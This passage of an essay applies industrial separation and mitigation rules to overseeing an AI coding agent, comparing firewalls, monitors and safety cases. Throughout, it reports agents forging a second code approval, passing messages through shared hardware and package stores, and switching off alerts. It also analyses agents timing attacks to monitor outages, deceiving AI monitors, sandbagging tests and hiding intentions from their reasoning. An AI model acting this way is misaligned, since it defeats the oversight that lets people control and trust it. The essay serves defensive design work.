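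Suppose a flight-control program must finish its calculation every 10 milliseconds. It takes 6 milliseconds when it runs alone, but 13 when a program on another core makes a large number of memory requests. The developers limit how many requests the other core can make, and the longest time they then measure is 8.5 milliseconds. They would have missed the problem if they had only tested the program alone, and might have missed it if the other core had made few requests during the test. They therefore need to test the program while loading the shared hardware as heavily as the other programs ever could.

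The developers can test the programs separately if they can show that the platform provides *robust partitioning*, which guarantees each program its own time and resources whatever the others do. Otherwise, they generally have to test with all the programs running in their final configuration, and a later change to one program may mean retesting the others.

The shared processor can also fail. Developers must be able to detect such failures and handle them safely, and AC 20-193 says they may do this partly with a "safety net" outside the processor. For example, a timer on another chip could switch to a backup computer if the main one stops reporting.

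A company whose transcript monitor runs on the agent's server could test the monitor in the same way, by putting a heavy load on the server's memory, disk and processor and checking whether alarms still arrive in time.

The comparison is weaker in two respects. First, flight software is fixed when regulators approve it, whereas a coding agent keeps writing and running new programs, so there is no final configuration to test. The company would need limits that hold for any program the agent might run, which makes partitioning much more important. Second, AC 20-193 addresses accidental interference, whereas an agent might look for a channel that the developers had missed. OpenAI's testing agents did find a way to pass messages through a shared processor.

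### The rules compared

| Hazard | Default | Allowed when separation is infeasible | Proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire in a nuclear plant (Appendix R) | A three-hour barrier between redundant trains | A one-hour barrier or a clear 20-foot gap, with detectors and automatic suppression; failing that, an independent means of shutdown | Fire ratings and measured distances, or a case for an exemption |
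| Bomb in an aircraft (14 CFR 25.795(c)(2)) | A gap of up to 5.05 feet, depending on the size of the fuselage | As much separation as practicable, and protection for one of the systems | Design and analysis for each affected zone and flight-critical system |
| Engine debris (14 CFR 25.903(d)(1) and AC 20-128A) | Critical parts outside the debris path | Separated duplicates, shields and a way to isolate hydraulic fluid | Drawings of debris paths, and a risk calculation with goals of 1 in 20, 1 in 40 and 1 in 10 |
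| Control failure in a chemical plant (IEC 61511) | A safety system separate from the control system | A shared device if the overall risk is acceptable; at most tenfold credit for each safeguard in an ordinary control system | A risk analysis that covers shared causes of failure |
| Interference between programs on one chip (AC 20-193) | No required distance, because the guidance assumes shared hardware | Sharing, if developers identify the interference channels and mitigate the interference | Verification of the mitigation, with all programs running together unless partitioning is robust |

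## Choosing between separation and mitigation for an AI system

Most of the industrial rules follow the same order. Designers separate redundant equipment as far as they can, add protection or mitigation where it still overlaps, and then show that the result is good enough. AC 20-193 is the exception, because it starts from shared hardware. A company that runs an AI agent can use a similar procedure:

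1. State the harm, and estimate how soon after the first failure it would be complete.
2. Separate the oversight layers from the agent and from each other wherever the work allows it.
3. For each item they still share, add mitigation that keeps working when that item fails.
4. If no such mitigation exists, provide an independent way to stop the run. If that is impossible or too slow, don't run the agent.
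5. Record the evidence for the decision, and the events that would reopen it.

The first step determines whether mitigation can count as a safeguard. In the running example, the monitor and the responder need about 25 minutes to stop a theft, but the agent can copy the code in under six. Unless the company slows the outgoing connection, its mitigation will fail every time, however accurate the monitor is.

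In the second step, "wherever the work allows it" can become an excuse for not separating the layers. If a researcher says the agent needs internet access, the company should ask what for. If the agent only needs software packages, staff can copy those in beforehand. A written list of the tasks that separation would prevent makes these claims easier to check.

People can easily get the third step wrong by choosing a mitigation that depends on the item it is supposed to cover. For example, if the company's warning about a login service outage is sent through a chat system that uses the same login, nobody will receive it. A text message over the phone network would get through.

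### Three designs for preventing code theft

Suppose the company is comparing three ways to stop the coding agent from sending code out. The invented failure rate for each is the share of attempted thefts that would succeed.

- **A strong barrier.** The cluster has no outside connection, and staff copy in the packages the agent needs. This fails 1% of the time, for example because someone has plugged in a cable for maintenance and forgotten it.
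- **A weaker barrier with mitigation.** A firewall allows traffic to approved addresses, and the alarms and the responder deal with anything harmful that gets past it. The firewall fails 5% of the time and the mitigation 15%, close to the result of the earlier failure-on-demand sum.
- **Mitigation alone.** This fails 15% of the time.

If the firewall and the mitigation fail independently, about 0.8% of attempted thefts succeed (5% × 15%). The weaker barrier with mitigation is then slightly better than the strong barrier.

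Now suppose that a tenth of the firewall's failures come from mistaken changes to the shared settings repository, and that these changes also silence the alarms. In those cases the mitigation never works. In the other nine-tenths it still fails 15% of the time, so the combined failure rate is

0.05 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15) = 1.2%

This is worse than the strong barrier. The firewall still fails 5% of the time, and the alarms still fail 15% of the time when the repository is in order. If the company tested the two separately, it would get the same results as before and choose the wrong design.

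The table shows how the combined failure rate depends on the shared cause. The strong barrier without mitigation fails 1% of the time in every row.

| Share of barrier failures that also blind the mitigation | Weaker barrier with mitigation | Strong barrier with the same mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75% | 0.15% |
| 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.20% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.24% |
| 50% | 2.9% | 0.58% |
| All | 5.0% | 1.0% |

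The ranking changes when the share reaches 5.9%, or about one firewall failure in 17. To show with 95% confidence that the real share is lower, the company would need to observe about 50 firewall failures, none of which blinded the alarms. If the firewall fails 5% of the time, that would take about 1,000 attempted thefts. Staff could instead open the firewall in 50 different ways and check whether the alarm sounds each time, but they would only test the failures they had thought of.

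Removing the shared cause is easier than measuring it. If the company moves the alarm settings out of the repository, the overall failure rate falls from 1.2% back to 0.75%. Halving the mitigation's own failure rate would probably cost far more and would only reduce the overall rate to 0.84%.

The last column shows that mitigation is worth adding to a strong barrier too, as long as it doesn't create a new way out of the cluster. The company might choose the weaker barrier anyway if its researchers need a live connection to an outside service. It should then treat the connection as an exception with an expiry date.

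The procedure gives a different answer for the corruption of research data. No barrier can prevent this, because the agent has to edit the data to do its job. The company is left with the 15% failure rate of mitigation alone, but it can limit the harm by sending a nightly copy of the data to storage that the agent can't alter. If someone notices the corruption within a week, the company loses at most a week's work. If nobody notices for a year, other results may depend on the bad data, and restoring a backup won't correct them.

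### Stopping the run, or not starting it

The fourth step needs a rule for what to do when nobody is sure. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one that OpenAI adopted after the July break-in. If an alert suggests that an agent has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the teams responsible to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

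The rule was slow for some harms, though. OpenAI also allowed itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so the pause might come an hour after the system first detected a problem. In the running example, even the slowed-down theft takes only 53 minutes, so it could finish before the pause.

In August 2026, OpenAI said it was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller ones to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards. This is a sensible middle course, and a company could similarly give its coding agent fewer permissions, shorter sessions or a less capable model. Smaller runs can't fully show whether a larger run would be safe, because the larger run may produce abilities that the smaller ones didn't.

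Commercial pressure makes this step the hardest to follow. According to InfoCom, OpenAI says its pauses put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it made such choices without knowing whether other laboratories had comparable standards. OpenAI proposes common standards so that more cautious companies don't fall behind, but it is still unclear how anyone would enforce them.

### The nuclear regulators' advice

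The comparison of the three designs assumes that the company can measure how often its alarms fail. But in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), three nuclear regulators, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC, state that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. They also say that testing alone can't give significant assurance that such a component is safe, because most AI systems are too complex.

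They suggest that designers rely instead on conventional equipment around the AI to limit what it can receive and produce. For example, an AI system might set the speed of a pump while a simple limiter keeps the speed within a set range. If every speed in that range is safe, the AI's mistakes can waste energy but can't cause an accident. The limiter should be as simple as possible, so that engineers can work out how it might fail.

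The regulators also consider how much time people have to check the AI's output. They sort AI uses by how serious a failure would be and how independently the system acts. For some serious uses, such as helping to design a safety system, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. For others, such as controlling a reactor, there may not be time. In that case, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to deal with its failures.

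This advice favours the strong barrier in the running example. An assessor who gave no credit to anything containing an AI monitor would rate the weaker barrier with mitigation at 5%, and mitigation alone at 100%. These ratings are too harsh if the monitor has caught most of the thefts in a realistic test. The log detector, which compares traffic with fixed thresholds, might also deserve some credit. But the ranking would not depend on a number that nobody can confirm.

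The CNSC, ONR and NRC acknowledge that conventional equipment can't always prevent the consequences of an AI failure. In some applications, they say, those consequences may be so serious that using AI at all would be very hard to justify. Their paper sets out non-binding principles, so a regulator could still accept or reject a particular design for other reasons.

In one of their examples, an AI system that seems to have little to do with safety recommends less maintenance on a power plant's turbine. The turbine then trips more often, and each trip can shut down the reactor and put extra demands on its protection system. A coding agent could similarly weaken its oversight by repeatedly setting off harmless alarms. The company should therefore count how often the agent triggers each layer and how often each layer fails.

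### A hazard that looks for weaknesses

The industrial rules are based on the assumption that hazards, such as fires, don't search for weak points, but a capable agent might wait until a safeguard is out of service. Suppose the coding agent's alarms are out of service 2% of the time. If the firewall fails at random, the failure will coincide with an outage one time in 50. If an agent has found a hole in the firewall and can tell when the alarms are off, it can use the hole during an outage every time. The layers might have passed every earlier test of independence, because only the agent's timing connects their failures.

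An agent's skill can be a shared cause of failure. Suppose the firewall's 5% failure rate means that one agent in 20 is skilled enough to get through. If the same skill lets that agent fool the monitor and the responder, the mitigation fails whenever the firewall does. The combined failure rate is then 5%, as in the last row of the table, and a third layer of similar difficulty might not reduce it. Against such an agent, one very strong layer is better than several moderate ones.

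Some incidents in 2026 support this objection. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracks them on his blog, quotes a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) report on tests in late July. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and it found 19 instances of unsanctioned action online across 122 attempts. In the most serious, an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It posed as a second person to approve the code, then thanked that person for the "independent verification". The attempt failed after a real participant recognised the malware and warned the others. If the project had accepted any change with two approvals, the agent could have supplied both.

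Text can also carry instructions between agents that share no hardware. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green on the agents in separate sandboxes that left each other instructions in a shared package store. Green argues that personal agents run by different people could pass instructions the same way through email, Slack and shared documents. An AI monitor that reads those documents might receive the instructions too.

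The industrial rules are still useful despite this objection, because agents also cause trouble by accident. For example, the OpenAI agent that switched off its security alerts in October had apparently misunderstood an instruction. The objection applies mainly to the numbers, because a failure rate from ordinary use may greatly understate how often oversight fails against an agent that is trying to get through.

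### Worst-case testing

A company can respond by testing whether the strongest attacker it can find gets through the layers, instead of measuring how often they fail in ordinary use. OpenAI already tests its training environment this way, using teams of its strongest models. Its September guidelines go further, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and recommend using versions of a model saved partway through training to attack every service the model could touch during that training.

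For the coding agent, the company could give a copy of the agent the firewall rules, the monitor's instructions and the maintenance schedule, and ask it to get a harmless file out without setting off an alarm. One success would be enough to reject the design until staff repaired it. If 200 attempts all failed, the company could be 95% confident that this attacker succeeds in less than 1.5% of attempts.

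That result applies only to this attacker and this design. The test is also consistent with a 1% success rate, which would mean about ten thefts in 1,000 further attempts. A more capable agent might succeed much more often, and a later firewall exception might make the test out of date.

The attacker may also deliberately hold back. Anthropic's 2024 sketches of safety arguments for more dangerous models describe a scenario in which developers can't rule out that a model is able to underperform deliberately in tests of its abilities, or to undermine monitoring. If the company has the agent test its own restraints, the agent can influence the evidence that they work. Attackers from another model family, or human specialists, would reduce this problem, but they may lack the agent's particular skills.

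### Lessons from security engineering

Computer security has always dealt with attackers who look for weaknesses. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that Avery Pennarun, who runs the networking company Tailscale, sees nothing fundamentally new about AI agents from a security point of view. He thinks companies should control them by the same principles they apply to ordinary users' network access. The company would then give the coding agent only the permissions its current task needs and design each layer on the assumption that an intruder has already defeated another, neither of which requires estimating a failure rate.

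Agents are less like ordinary users in their speed and in how well they can be deterred. A dishonest employee can try only a few things a day and risks prison, whereas an agent can try thousands of routes overnight and has no career to lose. Hugging Face drew a similar lesson from the July break-in, saying in a passage Willison quotes that agents greatly increase the number of paths an attacker can test and the speed at which it can replace those that fail. Small weaknesses that a human intruder might never have reached are therefore riskier to leave open.

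A company can use security engineering principles to compare designs, but a system that follows all of them may still have an unknown flaw. The company has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable or the system needs more safeguards.

Security specialists also disagree about what an alarm should monitor. According to Inc. Russia, Willison prefers detailed network logs and conventional analysis to AI monitors because a malicious model might suspect that another model is watching it and try to deceive that model. In his own posts, he stresses network monitoring but doesn't compare it with AI monitoring. On 23 July, he was puzzled that OpenAI had missed such a thorough breach, since he expected it to be monitoring network traffic closely. He later called OpenAI's monitoring lax and wrote that closely monitoring test sandboxes is "crucial".

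His preference makes sense for code theft, because an agent can't explain away a large transfer recorded in the logs. It makes less sense for data corruption, which may produce no outside traffic. The volume of records is also a problem. The magazine reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research and one of the July investigators, found it impossible to work through the evidence without AI. The head of Embroidery, which makes monitoring software, even considers a model's written reasoning the most reliable sign of trouble, since the July agents wrote down some of their plans to deceive.

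The company can use both, letting the log detector raise its own alarm and using the AI monitor for harms that the logs don't show. But the AI monitor shouldn't be able to cancel the detector's alarm, because then an agent that deceived the monitor would defeat both.

### Simple barriers that leave less to exploit

A company can also use barriers with so few parts that even a clever agent has little to attack. For example, if no cable connects the system to the outside, the agent can't attack the software that would run that connection. The nuclear regulators recommend simple technology because engineers can understand how it fails, but simplicity also leaves an attacker fewer places to look for weaknesses.

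Conventional technology isn't always simple. The package service that OpenAI's agents exploited in July was Artifactory, an ordinary commercial product from JFrog. Willison points out that the release notes for a later version list eight vulnerabilities that JFrog credits to OpenAI's staff. The service was conventional, but it contained enough code to hide several flaws, and a company would have been wrong to describe it as a barrier.

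An agent behind a simple barrier can also exploit people to get around it. Even if it can't reach the internet, it can give a researcher a plausible reason to copy a file to a laptop. The company could require a second person to approve every file that leaves the cluster, and that person shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation.

The objection is strongest for harms that no simple barrier can prevent, such as data corruption, because the company has to rely on monitors that a capable agent may be able to fool. The company can let the agent edit less, keep better backups or decide not to use the agent for that work.

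### How OpenAI weights its layers by stage

Separation also becomes harder as an AI system moves into everyday use. During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring because it is less certain that the model is aligned. As the model gains broader access in deployment, alignment and system-level controls become more important. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

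This shift is reasonable because a model that can't reach code, messages or the internet is of little use to the people who deploy it, and by then the company has had more time to study its behaviour. Monitoring also continues in most deployments, including all internal ones where a model uses tools.

But alignment is a property of the primary system, not an oversight layer. It can reduce how often the agent attempts harm, but it can't stop an attempt. With the invented figures, removing the firewall and relying on mitigation alone raises the share of attempted thefts that succeed from 1.2% to 15%, almost 13 times as many. To keep the number of successful thefts the same, the deployed agent would have to attempt theft about one-thirteenth as often as the agent behind the firewall.

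Showing that a model has improved that much is hard. If an agent has attempted no thefts in 1,000 test sessions, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 330. The agent may also behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *Safety Systems*, a list of the company's safety research, includes work on how agents' behaviour differs between safety evaluations and real use. OpenAI's September guidelines advise developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set limits that would block further progress.

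Confidence in alignment and confidence in monitoring can also be misplaced for the same reason, because both rest partly on what a model writes while it reasons. If the model learns to leave its bad intentions out of that reasoning, its developers will overestimate its alignment and its monitor will classify it as harmless. To make this less likely, the automated graders used in training should not have access to the model's reasoning, according to the guidelines.

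OpenAI's approach is reasonable for harms that people can reverse, or for which some barrier remains. But under the procedure, a company could not replace the last barrier against a fast and permanent harm with evidence of good behaviour. It would have to withhold the permission that makes the harm possible.

### Safety cases and what reopens a decision

In the fifth step, the company writes down why it thinks the design is good enough. Other industries call such a document a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) brought the idea to advanced AI and argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

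If the company has kept the firewall and slowed the outgoing connection, the code-theft part of the coding agent's safety case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|
| The firewall blocks unapproved addresses | A daily connection attempt from every server | One successful attempt, or any new exception |
| The alarms work when the firewall has failed | Drills in which staff open the firewall and send out harmless files | A missed alarm, or a new agent or monitor |
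| The responder can stop the agent without the company login | A monthly stop test with the login switched off | A failed test, or a change to the stop line |
| The alarms and responder are faster than the theft | A longest drill time of 40 minutes, against 53 minutes to copy the code | A faster connection, or a smaller file worth stealing |

The last column is as important as the evidence, because without it the company may keep relying on an argument about an agent or a firewall that it has since replaced. The table also shows that the drills are weak evidence about an agent that chooses when to act, because they use harmless files and known types of firewall failure.

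OpenAI has begun to use safety cases, but it calls them an "aspirational north star" for AI training. According to The Indian Express, it acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because new abilities emerge as models improve. Raj reports that OpenAI still requires an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. With so many jobs, approval could become routine. If hundreds of jobs rely on one standard argument, a mistake in that argument is a shared cause of failure for all of them.

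A safety case should also expire when the agent becomes more capable. OpenAI's leaders have proposed capability limits that a developer could exceed only after showing that its safeguards are adequate. InfoCom reports that the test for the first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model, since OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that laboratories can't easily compare perplexity values and that perplexity doesn't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A coding agent could therefore become much better at evading its oversight without crossing the limit. A company would do better to reconsider its decision whenever the agent beats a previous result in the worst-case tests.

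People outside the company can check a safety case without facing the developer's deadlines or sharing its loyalties. External reviewers have begun to examine how well developers monitor their agents, although Zvi's newsletter *AI #195* describes OpenAI's newest evaluators as only "somewhat embedded".

An outside organisation can also become a shared cause of failure. Willison has collected reports of tests by the company Irregular in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all got into real organisations' systems. The four developers are competitors with separate staff and computers, but they had hired the same tester. Meta blamed its incident on a mistake in Irregular's configuration.

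After an incident at one developer, every other company with the same supplier should therefore reconsider its choice between separation and mitigation. This depends on the first developer telling the others, as OpenAI did in July. Google also learned of its own cases that month but did not make them public until *The Wall Street Journal* asked about them in September.
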